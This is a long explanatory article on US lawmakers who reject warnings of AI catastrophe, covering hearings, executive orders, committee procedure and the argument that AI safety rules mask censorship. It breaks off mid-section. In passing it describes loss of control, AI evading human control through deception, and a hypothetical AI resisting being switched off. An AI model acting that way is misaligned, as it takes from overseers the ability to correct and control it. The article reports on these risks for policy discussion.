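# Members of Congress who reject warnings of AI catastrophe: their arguments and their influence on committees

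## The warnings Congress has heard and the powers of its committees

Since 2023, scientists, company executives and policy researchers have told the United States Congress that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some members of Congress reject that claim, and others refuse to base legislation on it. The best known is Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee since January 2025. But skeptics come from both parties and both chambers, and their reasons differ widely.

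The warnings concern catastrophic risk, a broad term that includes mass-casualty attacks planned with an AI system's help, the collapse of infrastructure, and loss of control, which means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. People who give these warnings mostly point to a trend in which developers keep building more capable systems and giving them more freedom to act, while the methods for keeping those systems to their operators' intentions remain imperfect. People disagree about how much of the danger is still theoretical, and the dispute has grown since a series of incidents in 2026 with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

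### How the claim reached Congress

A hearing on May 16, 2023, brought the subject to wide notice. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified with Christina Montgomery of IBM before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing an AI-generated imitation of his own voice. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023), the suggestions at the hearing included a federal agency to write rules for AI and a right for injured people to sue the companies. Most of the dangers in that account are familiar: lost privacy, biased decisions, cloned voices and election misinformation. Two weeks later, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction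 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The House Science Committee held its own hearing on June 22. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California, spoke of misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity, then added that some people had "posited existential risks", without endorsing or dismissing the claim. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, also gives the testimony of Jason Matheny, head of the policy research organization RAND. Matheny wanted developers to assess risks before they trained very large models and to run adversarial tests before they released them. He also wanted companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far beyond the models of the day. He argued that a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. Another witness, the venture investor Shahin Farshchi, was instead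 worried that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were using their computing power to entrench themselves. He said that training the most advanced models already cost more than $100 million.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took the subject outside the committees. Starting in September 2023, he held closed meetings of senators, executives and critics, called the AI Insight Forums, and in 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap based on them. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), the roadmap aimed to increase innovation, strengthen national security and protect against AI's effects on jobs and cybersecurity.

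By autumn 2026, warnings of AI catastrophe had moved from testimony into legislative proposals. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Two weeks later, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, proposed a framework. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes the framework as six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks "and other AI harms".

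### Biden's order and the changes of control

Between the first hearings and these bills, the main federal policy on the subject began and ended without a vote in Congress. This was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which rested partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Matheny had proposed four months earlier, to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. It did not require a license or ban any model.

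Biden's order also dealt with discrimination by algorithms, privacy, workers, and labels for AI-made content. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI, and the administration then set up an AI Safety Institute there. In Congress, "AI safety" can mean reducing catastrophic risk or controlling biased and false output. The order pursued both, and members who objected to controls on output often attacked the whole order.

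The dates that matter most for the committees are these:

- **October 30, 2023.** Biden signs the executive order.
- **January 3, 2025.** Republicans take control of the Senate. They already hold the House, and have since January 2023.
- **January 20, 2025.** President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signs a replacement which, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group, rolls back several more Biden-era directives and calls for a government-wide AI action plan. Later that year his administration renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
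- **November 3, 2026.** Democrats win the Senate, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported that night. It was then still too early to call the House, but Miller (2026), in *Balance of power latest*, had Democratic majorities in both chambers by the next day.
- **January 3, 2027.** The new Congress convenes and Democrats gain the power to subpoena, a date from which Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, already count a long list of promised inquiries.

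Congress had never written the reporting rule into statute, so Trump could remove it with a signature. A more durable rule has to pass through the committees.

### Rejecting the risk, the motives or the law

"Skeptic" is a loose word for members who oppose such a law. A legislator can doubt that the danger is real, distrust the people who warn of it, or object to the rules they ask for. Members often combine these positions, but they can hold any one without the others.

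Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, told The New York Times in 2023 that he spent a lot of time explaining to colleagues that the chief threats from AI would not come from evil robots. He did not conclude that Congress should leave AI alone, and he later chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, whose 2024 report made dozens of recommendations for federal policy.

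Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, distrusts the AI companies and is also alarmed about their products. At the Altman hearing he objected to a new agency because industries tend to capture their regulators, and he asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. In 2025 he joined Blumenthal in a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing, including for loss of control. A harsher form of distrust was common among Republicans by September 2026. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes members who scoffed at the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab while seeming to trust the technology itself. Unlike Hawley, they reject the risk as well as the motives behind the warnings.

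Cruz's remarks that same month suggest that he objects to the remedy. In TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), he repeats Musk's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, though this doesn't show that he believes it. He also told Politico, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Nellis (2026), a hostile commentator, quotes the line in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. Cruz is arguing there about who should build dangerous machines and accepting, at least for the sake of argument, that somebody will.

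Members who reject the warnings for different reasons need different answers. A demonstration that an AI system resists being switched off ought to sway a member who thinks such behavior is science fiction. It would do little to persuade one who distrusts the company that ran it, and it might strengthen the case of one who wants American firms to reach the technology first.

### What a chair controls

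Most of these disagreements take effect in committee, because most bills go no further. The Senate alone refers about 3,000 bills and resolutions to its committees in each two-year Congress, and the committees act on only a fraction of them, according to the U.S. Senate's *Committee Functions*. Each committee's chair is always a member of the majority party. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that the chair has the chief authority over the committee's agenda and picks the bills that will get a hearing or a markup, the session at which members debate, amend and vote on a text. A chair who dislikes a bill can therefore block it by leaving it off the agenda, without having to argue against it.

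A chair's influence is hard to measure because most bills never get a markup. The absence of one for an AI safety bill therefore proves little without further evidence that the chair wanted it to fail or that the bill had the votes to pass.

Chairs also have power over what members and the public hear at hearings. Staff find and often interview possible witnesses, and the chair sends the invitations and sets the subject. Committees usually try for a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that they are free to invite only witnesses who share one view. They also choose the order of testimony, which can let one witness rebut another. The 2023 House Science hearing was titled "Advancing Innovation in the National Interest", and its chair, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, opened by asking how Congress could support innovation in AI. Matheny, one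 of five witnesses, was still able to ask for safety tests, though they were not the subject of the hearing.

The chair normally chooses both the bill for a markup and the version of its text that members will amend. That version may be the bill as introduced, a new draft, or a full substitute. Members write their amendments to fit the chosen text, so the choice affects what they can easily change. But chairs still need votes, and a majority of the committee must be physically present to send a bill to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024).

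### What a ranking member can do

The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, lacks the chair's control over the agenda but has ways to change a bill or slow it down. In a Senate markup, members may debate an amendment for as long as they wish. The ranking member can therefore offer amendments, force members to put their disagreement on the record and prolong the markup of a contested bill, which gives the chair a reason to bargain beforehand. Cruz was ranking member when he offered amendments to AI bills at a Commerce markup in 2024.

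Limits on meeting times can also delay committees. Most Senate committees may not meet once the Senate has been in session for two hours, or after 2 p.m., unless the leaders of both parties consent. The leaders nearly always consent, but senators sometimes invoke the rule as a protest or to hold up a particular measure, and the Congressional Research Service (2018) found that they were doing so more often.

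The minority members of a committee have a right to call their own witnesses at hearings. If a majority of them ask before a Senate hearing ends, the committee must give their chosen witnesses at least one day to testify, and the House has a similar rule. Senators rarely invoke this right because chairs usually agree to some minority witnesses in advance. When senators do invoke it, the chair still sets the date and place, decides whether witnesses appear singly or in panels, may add other witnesses, and can limit testimony to the announced subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015).

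A ranking member alone cannot force a hearing. On December 3, 2026, a month before her party's takeover, Cantwell was still asking Cruz and Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, in writing for a joint hearing with the commerce secretary about AI chips reaching China, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026). Senate rules let three members request a special meeting and a majority of the committee force one. A united minority would need at least one majority-party member to join it, and the chair would still preside. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees* describes this procedure as rarely used but suggests that the possibility of it may encourage chairs to schedule meetings their colleagues want.

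### Ways around a committee

A bill can still advance when a committee chair opposes it. Under the Senate's Rule XIV, a senator can have a bill placed on the chamber's calendar without referral to a committee, and the Senate can do the same by unanimous consent, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Bypassing Senate Committees*. A senator can also offer the text as a floor amendment to another bill, often even an unrelated one. Large bills that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defense authorization, attract many such additions.

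In the House, majority leaders control the floor much more tightly. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Or they can ask the Rules Committee to set terms for debating a particular bill, which then needs only a simple majority to pass. If leaders refuse to bring up a bill, members can try to force a vote with a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures and so usually needs support from both parties.

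Legislation that takes any of these routes still faces the final votes. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 senators, and Democrats will have 56 from January, counting two independents who sit with them. Trump has promised to veto their agenda, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Skeptics who lose their chairs will therefore keep some power to block legislation.

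### Who held the chairs

Four committees come up repeatedly in the dispute. Senate Commerce and House Science both deal with NIST and federal technology policy. House Energy and Commerce covers consumer protection, communications, and energy, and House Judiciary covers civil liberties and competition law.

| Committee | Chair, 2023–24 | Ranking member, 2023–24 | Chair, 2025–26 | Ranking member, 2025–26 |
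|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell (D) | Ted Cruz (R) | Ted Cruz (R) | Maria Cantwell (D) |
| House Judiciary | Jim Jordan (R) | Jerrold Nadler (D) | Jim Jordan (R) | Jamie Raskin (D) |
| House Science | Frank Lucas (R) | Zoe Lofgren (D) | Brian Babin (R) | Zoe Lofgren (D) |
| House Energy and Commerce | Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R) | Frank Pallone (D) | Brett Guthrie (R) | Frank Pallone (D) |

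Only Senate Commerce changed parties, with Cantwell and Cruz trading places, so it is the best place to look for a chair's effect. The three House committees had Republican chairs throughout, but not all of them were skeptics. Lucas told his 2023 hearing that progress in AI need not come at the expense of safety, and he asked for "proper safeguards without overregulation".

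## AI safety as a cover for censorship

Some Republicans oppose AI safety laws because they expect officials to use them to control what chatbots tell people. They say the Biden administration pressed social media platforms to delete lawful posts, found that the pressure worked, and began to build the same kind of control over AI. They conclude that a new AI agency would become a censor, whatever job Congress gave it.

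The claim that AI safety is a cover for censorship is about officials, so a member could accept it and still believe every warning about engineered viruses or runaway systems. The evidence for it is mainly emails, grant applications and guidance documents that committee staff have collected since 2023.

### The argument, from Facebook to a new agency

Jim Jordan of Ohio, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, set out most of the argument on February 6, 2024, at a hearing on AI held by his subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. According to the committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), he began by discussing jawboning, informal government pressure on private companies to suppress lawful speech. He said White House staff had told Facebook to take down posts, some of them true, and had asked YouTube why it left up videos that broke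 none of its rules. He argued that the companies gave in because they needed the administration's goodwill on other matters.

Jordan then said that before the 2020 election, some universities and nonprofit groups had joined a partnership with the government that sent platforms thousands of links to posts it wanted removed. He said federal grants were now paying researchers to build AI tools that could do the same work in real time and on a far larger scale.

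Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, applied the argument to AI models themselves. He told the subcommittee that a panic over AI could let a few people decide which ideas, and even which questions, to permit in the name of "safety or alignment". (Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend.) His worry has a technical basis, because the methods that teach a model to refuse a request for nerve agent instructions can also teach it to refuse a question about vaccines. A regulator with power over the first kind of refusal might want power over the second.

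Senator Ted Cruz cites the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as a precedent for a safety agency becoming involved in censorship. Congress created CISA in 2018, without a dissenting vote, to protect government networks and vital systems such as power grids. By the 2020 election, its staff were forwarding complaints about posts to social media companies, a practice they called "switchboarding". The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a report that Cruz released in late September 2025, urges members considering new AI agencies to remember how CISA's role changed.

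### How well the social media history holds up

Jordan's House Judiciary Committee published a long account of the White House campaign in May 2024. According to the committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), officials pressured Facebook, YouTube and Amazon for months, and by the end of 2021 all three had changed their moderation policies in ways that addressed the criticism. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, said in August 2024 that the administration had pressured his company over COVID-19 posts. Lee Fang, a journalist who testified at Jordan's hearing, described a smaller case in which CISA received a mistaken tip about a New York Times reporter who had posted about a slow vote count in Green Bay, Wisconsin. The agency passed the tip on without checking it, and Twitter hid the post from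 most users.

There is good evidence of pressure, but its effect is harder to show because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts about vaccines and elections. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over the campaign, largely because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had caused their injuries. The justices did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Five technology organizations that answered questions from Cruz's staff denied that CISA had directed their moderation or described little contact with it. Meta wrote that its moderation decisions were its own, and Reddit wrote that its dealings with the agency had never concerned content. The organizations would probably have given similar answers even if they had yielded to the pressure.

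Democrats reply that Republicans also pressured platforms. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on House Judiciary, entered several news articles into the record of a later committee hearing. They covered the first Trump administration's requests to platforms, including one to Facebook about posts on tearing down statues. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it does little to answer the argument, because if both parties pressure platforms when in power, a member has more reason to worry about giving either of them an AI agency.

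### The science grants

On the day of his February 2024 hearing, Jordan released a staff report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. In September 2021 the NSF had given $750,000 to each of 12 teams for work on trust in online communication, and the next year it chose six for awards of about $5 million each. The Washington Times (2024) reported that House investigators put the total at nearly $40 million.

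The projects used AI to find or answer false claims online. Course Correct, run by researchers in the University of Wisconsin system, was a dashboard to help journalists see where misinformation was spreading. WiseDex, at the University of Michigan, was a service for platforms. In notes for a presentation to the foundation, quoted in the report, its developers offered to help companies by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Jordan also read out a proposal that described Americans who hold the Bible and the Constitution sacred and prefer primary sources to expert consensus, as if this made them a problem.

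Katelynn Richardson, a reporter who had written about the grants, told the subcommittee that the foundation responded to her questions by drawing up a media strategy that told researchers to stress the "pro-democracy" side of their work. Its staff also considered taking videos about the projects off YouTube, she said. She also reported that the foundation denied censoring anyone or working directly with platforms. Jordan was dissatisfied with what the foundation had handed over and subpoenaed its internal records within hours of releasing the report, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024).

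At the hearing, Stacey Plaskett of the Virgin Islands, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, called the session the sixth on the same topic and spent most of her opening statement on Donald Trump's threats against his opponents. She also submitted poems from ChatGPT, each praising a different member as the best politician in the country. Most of the members praised were Republicans, and one was Jordan. The next day, three Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees the foundation, replied more fully in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They accused Jordan of intimidating scientists, some of them students who had received death threats, and defended the research as a response to disinformation from Russia, China and other adversaries.

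Neither reply addresses the line about censorship, which is hard to defend. But the grants are weak evidence about AI safety. They paid for tools that use AI to sort what people post, while the argument against an AI agency is about controls on what AI systems produce. The foundation also made the first awards two years before Biden's AI order and justified them as research on misinformation. The grants do show that federal officials were willing to pay for help managing public opinion, and that some grantees saw nothing wrong with calling the result censorship.

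### "Censorship's Next Frontier" and the letters to AI companies

The subcommittee's second report, "Censorship's Next Frontier", came out in December 2024 and dealt with AI models directly. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who served on the subcommittee, summarizes it in an opinion article, *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026). By her account, the staff found that the Biden administration had pressed private companies to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs". She says the staff also found that AI companies had hurried to comply, and had even let the government inspect new models before releasing them.

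Only the inspections relate to catastrophic risk. Equity and biased output belong to the other meaning of AI safety, which is control over what a model tells its users. The report treats both as parts of one effort to control AI, and the main dispute is whether they were.

On March 13, 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. He asked for all their documents from January 2020 to January 2025 on the moderation, suppression or restriction of "the content, input, or output of an AI model", according to MacTech's *House Judiciary Committee chairman wants info about potential censorship pressure* (2025), which prints part of the letter to Apple. Jordan wrote that he was investigating the Biden administration, but the period also includes the last year of Trump's first term.

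Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* and reports from other outlets called these demands subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee's own list, *Letters*, records them as letters requesting information and labels other demands from the same weeks as subpoenas. A company can decline a letter, but not a subpoena, without legal penalty.

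A year later Jordan did invoke subpoenas, but on another subject. In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, including the AI developers OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with foreign regulators. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that companies had by then handed over thousands of documents about their dealings with the European Commission. When Hageman made her case in July 2026, she relied on the two staff reports from 2024 and cited nothing from the 16 letters. If the companies that received those letters had produced an email in which an official told them to change a chatbot's political answers, she would have had good reason to quote it.

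### Cruz's report and hearings

Cruz's report is mostly about CISA, for which it draws on depositions, internal messages and the agency's dealings with its inspector general. Its AI chapter is only a few pages long and relies largely on public documents. In that chapter, staff make three complaints.

One complaint is about NIST's 2024 guidance for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The staff quote its warnings about hateful content, bias and misinformation and read them as instructions to monitor speech. Another is about red-teaming, which in computer security means a mock attack to find weaknesses before hackers do. Biden's order also applied the word to tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The last complaint is about the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to computing power. Its planners wanted it to promote diversity and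 reduce bias, and Cruz's staff feared that, like the National Science Foundation, it would pay for censorship tools. The award they single out went to a project at the University of California, Berkeley, that tests how well language models measure such things as income inequality and the representation of race in stories, which is hard to see as a censorship tool.

The report also cites memos from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, under a heading about plans to censor AI. The memos, dated May 2023 and May 2024, set up a group of department lawyers to advise on new technology, which is not a plan for censorship. Cruz's staff fault the 2023 memo for not mentioning the First Amendment, a reasonable complaint given CISA's record. The department hurt its own case by keeping that memo from the committee for eight months.

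The staff's conclusions are more cautious than the heading. The staff write that the administration was "beginning to establish" a censorship apparatus, and that it "may have been only a matter of time" before it used one. The AI chapter gives no example of a chatbot withholding or altering a lawful answer because an official asked.

Cruz held two hearings in October 2025 under the title "Shut Your App". His prepared remarks for the first appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: We Must Better Protect Americans from Government Jawboning*. In them, he said that the Biden administration had "volun-told" AI developers to let NIST test their products for misinformation and "harmful" speech. Two of the witnesses had lost accounts or audiences on social media in cases that did not involve AI, Alex Berenson over COVID-19 and Sean Davis over mail-in voting.

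Democrats on the committee had asked for a hearing of their own after Brendan Carr, Trump's chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticized the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show and ABC suspended him. Cruz had already objected to Carr's remarks, and he told the hearing that no official of either party should engage in jawboning. This suggests that his position is not simply partisan, but in the subtitle of his report he blames the Biden administration for turning CISA into "the Thought Police", even though the agency was already forwarding complaints about posts in 2020, under Trump.

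At the second hearing, Cruz questioned Google and Meta. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: Big Tech Caved to Biden Pressure to Censure* describes his plan for a JAWBONE Act, which would let people seek redress from the government when officials get their speech removed. His report goes further on AI, recommending that Congress consider no new AI regulation until it has barred existing federal AI programs from curtailing speech. Cruz had pursued a similar aim in 2024 with an amendment on equity rules. If Congress followed the report's recommendation, a bill on biological weapons would have to wait for a law on speech.

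### What Lutnick said, and what he kept

The Trump administration adopted the censorship argument when it renamed the AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives no examples of such censorship or regulations.

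Under the same statement, the center will make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for national security risks, with a focus on "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick gave the center this focus after accusing the old institute of using national security as a cover for censorship. FedScoop, which covers federal technology news, judged the center's main role to be "more or less the same", and Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory".

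There is no contradiction if the complaint was only about bias and misinformation. Trump's AI Action Plan, which followed in July, supports that reading. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks, but called for continued testing of advanced models for national security risks.

### Biden's order and the NIST guidance, clause by clause

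NIST's generative AI guidance lists 12 categories of risk, none of them named for loss of control. Four concern speech, bias or offensive material: dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias; "information integrity", which includes misinformation; and obscene or abusive content. Two concern weapons and cyberattack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024), a comment on the draft, deals with one of these two, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other six are data privacy, environmental impacts, intellectual property, the supply chain for AI components, people's overreliance on AI, and "confabulation", NIST's term for falsehoods that a model states confidently.

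Cruz's report quotes the four speech categories and leaves out the other eight. But the four do appear in NIST's text, and they are broad enough that a member can conclude from the text alone that NIST was advising companies about lawful speech.

It is less clear whether the advice amounted to pressure. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that the guidance supplements a general framework that NIST meant "for voluntary use". Cruz's staff reply that it was "not merely guidance", because NIST also started a testing program called ARIA and looked for participants among companies that had signed Biden's voluntary pledge on AI. A company may find it awkward to refuse an agency whose goodwill it needs, which is how jawboning works. But the ARIA pilot plan that the staff cite was fairly harmless. In one exercise, testers tried to get chatbots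 to give away the plots of television episodes.

Biden's order did impose duties on companies, so its wording matters more. Its main provisions on safety and bias divide as follows:

| Part of the order | Subject | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the most powerful models (section 4.2) | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | AI companies |
| Infrastructure and biological threats (4.3 and 4.4) | Cyberattack, weapons | Mainly federal agencies |
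| Labels for AI-made content (4.5) | Speech, including deepfakes and sexual abuse images | Federal agencies |
| Civil rights (7) | Biased decisions in courts, benefits, hiring and housing | Federal agencies |
| The government's own use of AI (10) | Speech and bias, among other subjects | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers |

The reporting rule was the order's main direct requirement for AI developers, and it applied to models that the order defined by their dangers. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These are almost exactly what people mean by catastrophic risk, and the definition does not mention bias or misinformation.

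The order's safety rules overlapped with concerns about censorship in one place, the requirement that companies report the results of red-team tests that followed NIST's guidance. The order's definition of red-teaming covered discriminatory outputs, so NIST could have written tests for bias, and companies would have had to report the results. Until NIST finished that guidance, companies had to report the results listed in the order itself. Most items on the list concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but one was "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", which is vague enough to include political persuasion. None of this required companies to change their models, but anyone who believes that officials can use such reports to pressure companies informally would want tighter wording.

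Skeptics can also point to Section 10, which told the White House budget office to recommend safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI that agencies use. Much lawful speech is inflammatory. The recommendations were for the government's own systems, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public might well adjust it for both.

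Most of the evidence the two committees gathered concerns speech. The science grants are entirely about misinformation. Jordan asks about content moderation in his letters, and Cruz's AI chapter is mainly about bias and offensive output. Only the definition of red-teaming and the inspections before release substantially affect work on weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

The published results of those inspections count against Hageman, who cites the inspections as evidence of a censorship regime. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to new models. The institute and its British counterpart published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development and, for Claude, how easily users could get around its safeguards. They did not report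 scores for political bias or misinformation.

### Whether a testing agency would drift

Cruz has a good answer to this kind of reading, which is that CISA's founding law also looked harmless because its text was about infrastructure and cybersecurity. The Obama administration had designated election systems as critical infrastructure, and officials extended their work from there to posts about elections. A law that mentions only bioweapons and cyberattacks could be stretched in the same way if an official decided that false claims about a vaccine are a biosecurity problem.

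That shows that a narrow purpose is not enough, and supporters of AI testing should concede this. But CISA is only one agency. NIST's testing group was little more than a year old when Trump took office, and its publications up to then stayed close to national security. Cruz wants Congress to forbid federal AI programs from curtailing speech, which suggests he thinks careful drafting can contain the risk. Congress could put that prohibition in the same bill that sets up tests for weapons or loss of control. A member who fully accepts the censorship argument has grounds to demand such a clause. That member has reason to vote against the tests altogether only if they believe that officials would ignore the clause and courts would let them.

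Supporters of the bias provisions can also argue that when software screens job applicants or decides who gets benefits, a biased output is a decision about a person, and civil rights law already covers such decisions. The order's civil rights section dealt mostly with these uses. The defense is weaker for a chatbot's answers to political questions, where demanding less "harmful bias" comes close to demanding different opinions.

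### The order against "woke AI"

The clearest federal attempt to influence the viewpoint of chatbots was President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology that distorts AI. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Contracts must include the order's terms, and a supplier that breaks them may have to pay the costs of removing its model.

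Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies in letters to fight Trump's executive order. His office's *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional"* reports his view that Republicans mistake factual answers for bias against conservatives. He pointed out that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had told users that its maker "tried to train me to appeal to the right", and that congressional Republicans had not minded. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, but the double standard Markey describes doesn't depend on it. In the letters, Markey argued that the government should not use its purchasing power to push companies toward "certain political viewpoints".

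Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that a government may choose what it buys, and that the order says Washington should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Suppliers can also meet part of its demands by disclosing the instructions they give their models. But section 10 of Biden's order also worked through agencies' own use of AI, and Cruz's staff cite the resulting purchasing guidance as evidence of censorship. If that guidance put pressure on suppliers, Trump's purchasing rules do too. Trump's order is also more explicit about the opinions it opposes, since it names an ideology, while Biden's listed kinds of harm.

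Other Republican officials have gone further than the order. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over how their chatbots answered questions about Trump. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls this the logical opposite of Jordan's complaint, because Bailey thought the companies were controlling their models too little. In 2026 the Trump administration labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Defense Department use its systems without restrictions, including for surveillance of Americans. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes the step as unprecedented. The dispute was about military use of AI, not opinions, but it shows how much leverage the government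 has over a developer even without an AI safety law.

### Hageman's bill

Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act on June 11, 2026. It would let citizens sue federal employees who "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI company to take certain actions because of someone's viewpoint. According to the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), these actions include suppressing or altering a model's outputs, filtering its training data, denying a person access to it, and collecting users' prompts to penalize lawful expression. Because "encourage" is a broad term, the bill would cover the friendly suggestions that make jawboning so hard to prove.

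Her office presents the bill as a way to carry out Trump's AI policy framework of March 2026, which called on Congress to stop agencies from coercing AI companies for partisan or ideological ends. The office also cites the "woke AI" order. But that order contemplates officials telling suppliers to remove ideas about diversity from their models, which is arguably directing companies to alter outputs on the basis of ideology. Unless the bill exempts purchasing, it could expose officials who enforce the order to lawsuits.

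The bill's test is whether an official acts against a viewpoint, which is a more useful criterion than whether the work is called "safety". Going by the summary from Hageman's office, the bill would probably not affect a NIST employee who urges a company to make its model refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes, because that employee is not acting against anyone's opinion.

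## Safety rules as regulatory overreach

Some members would oppose a broad AI safety law even if it barred officials from interfering with anyone's opinions. They argue that such a law would do more damage than the dangers it addresses. Cruz has made this case most fully. His alternative, which he calls light-touch regulation, is a few narrow rules aimed at specific abuses.

His argument rests on four premises: the internet flourished in the United States because Washington mostly left it alone; Europe regulated and fell behind; fear of a new technology creates agencies that remain after the fear has passed; and China gains from any American delay. A member who accepts all four can admit that AI carries some danger and still vote against almost any general safety law.

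### The internet in the 1990s

In 2024 Cruz and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, published an op-ed titled "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". They began by crediting President Clinton's approach to the early internet with "extraordinary economic growth and prosperity", according to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026). Kraus, who used to work for a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, wrote this analysis for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

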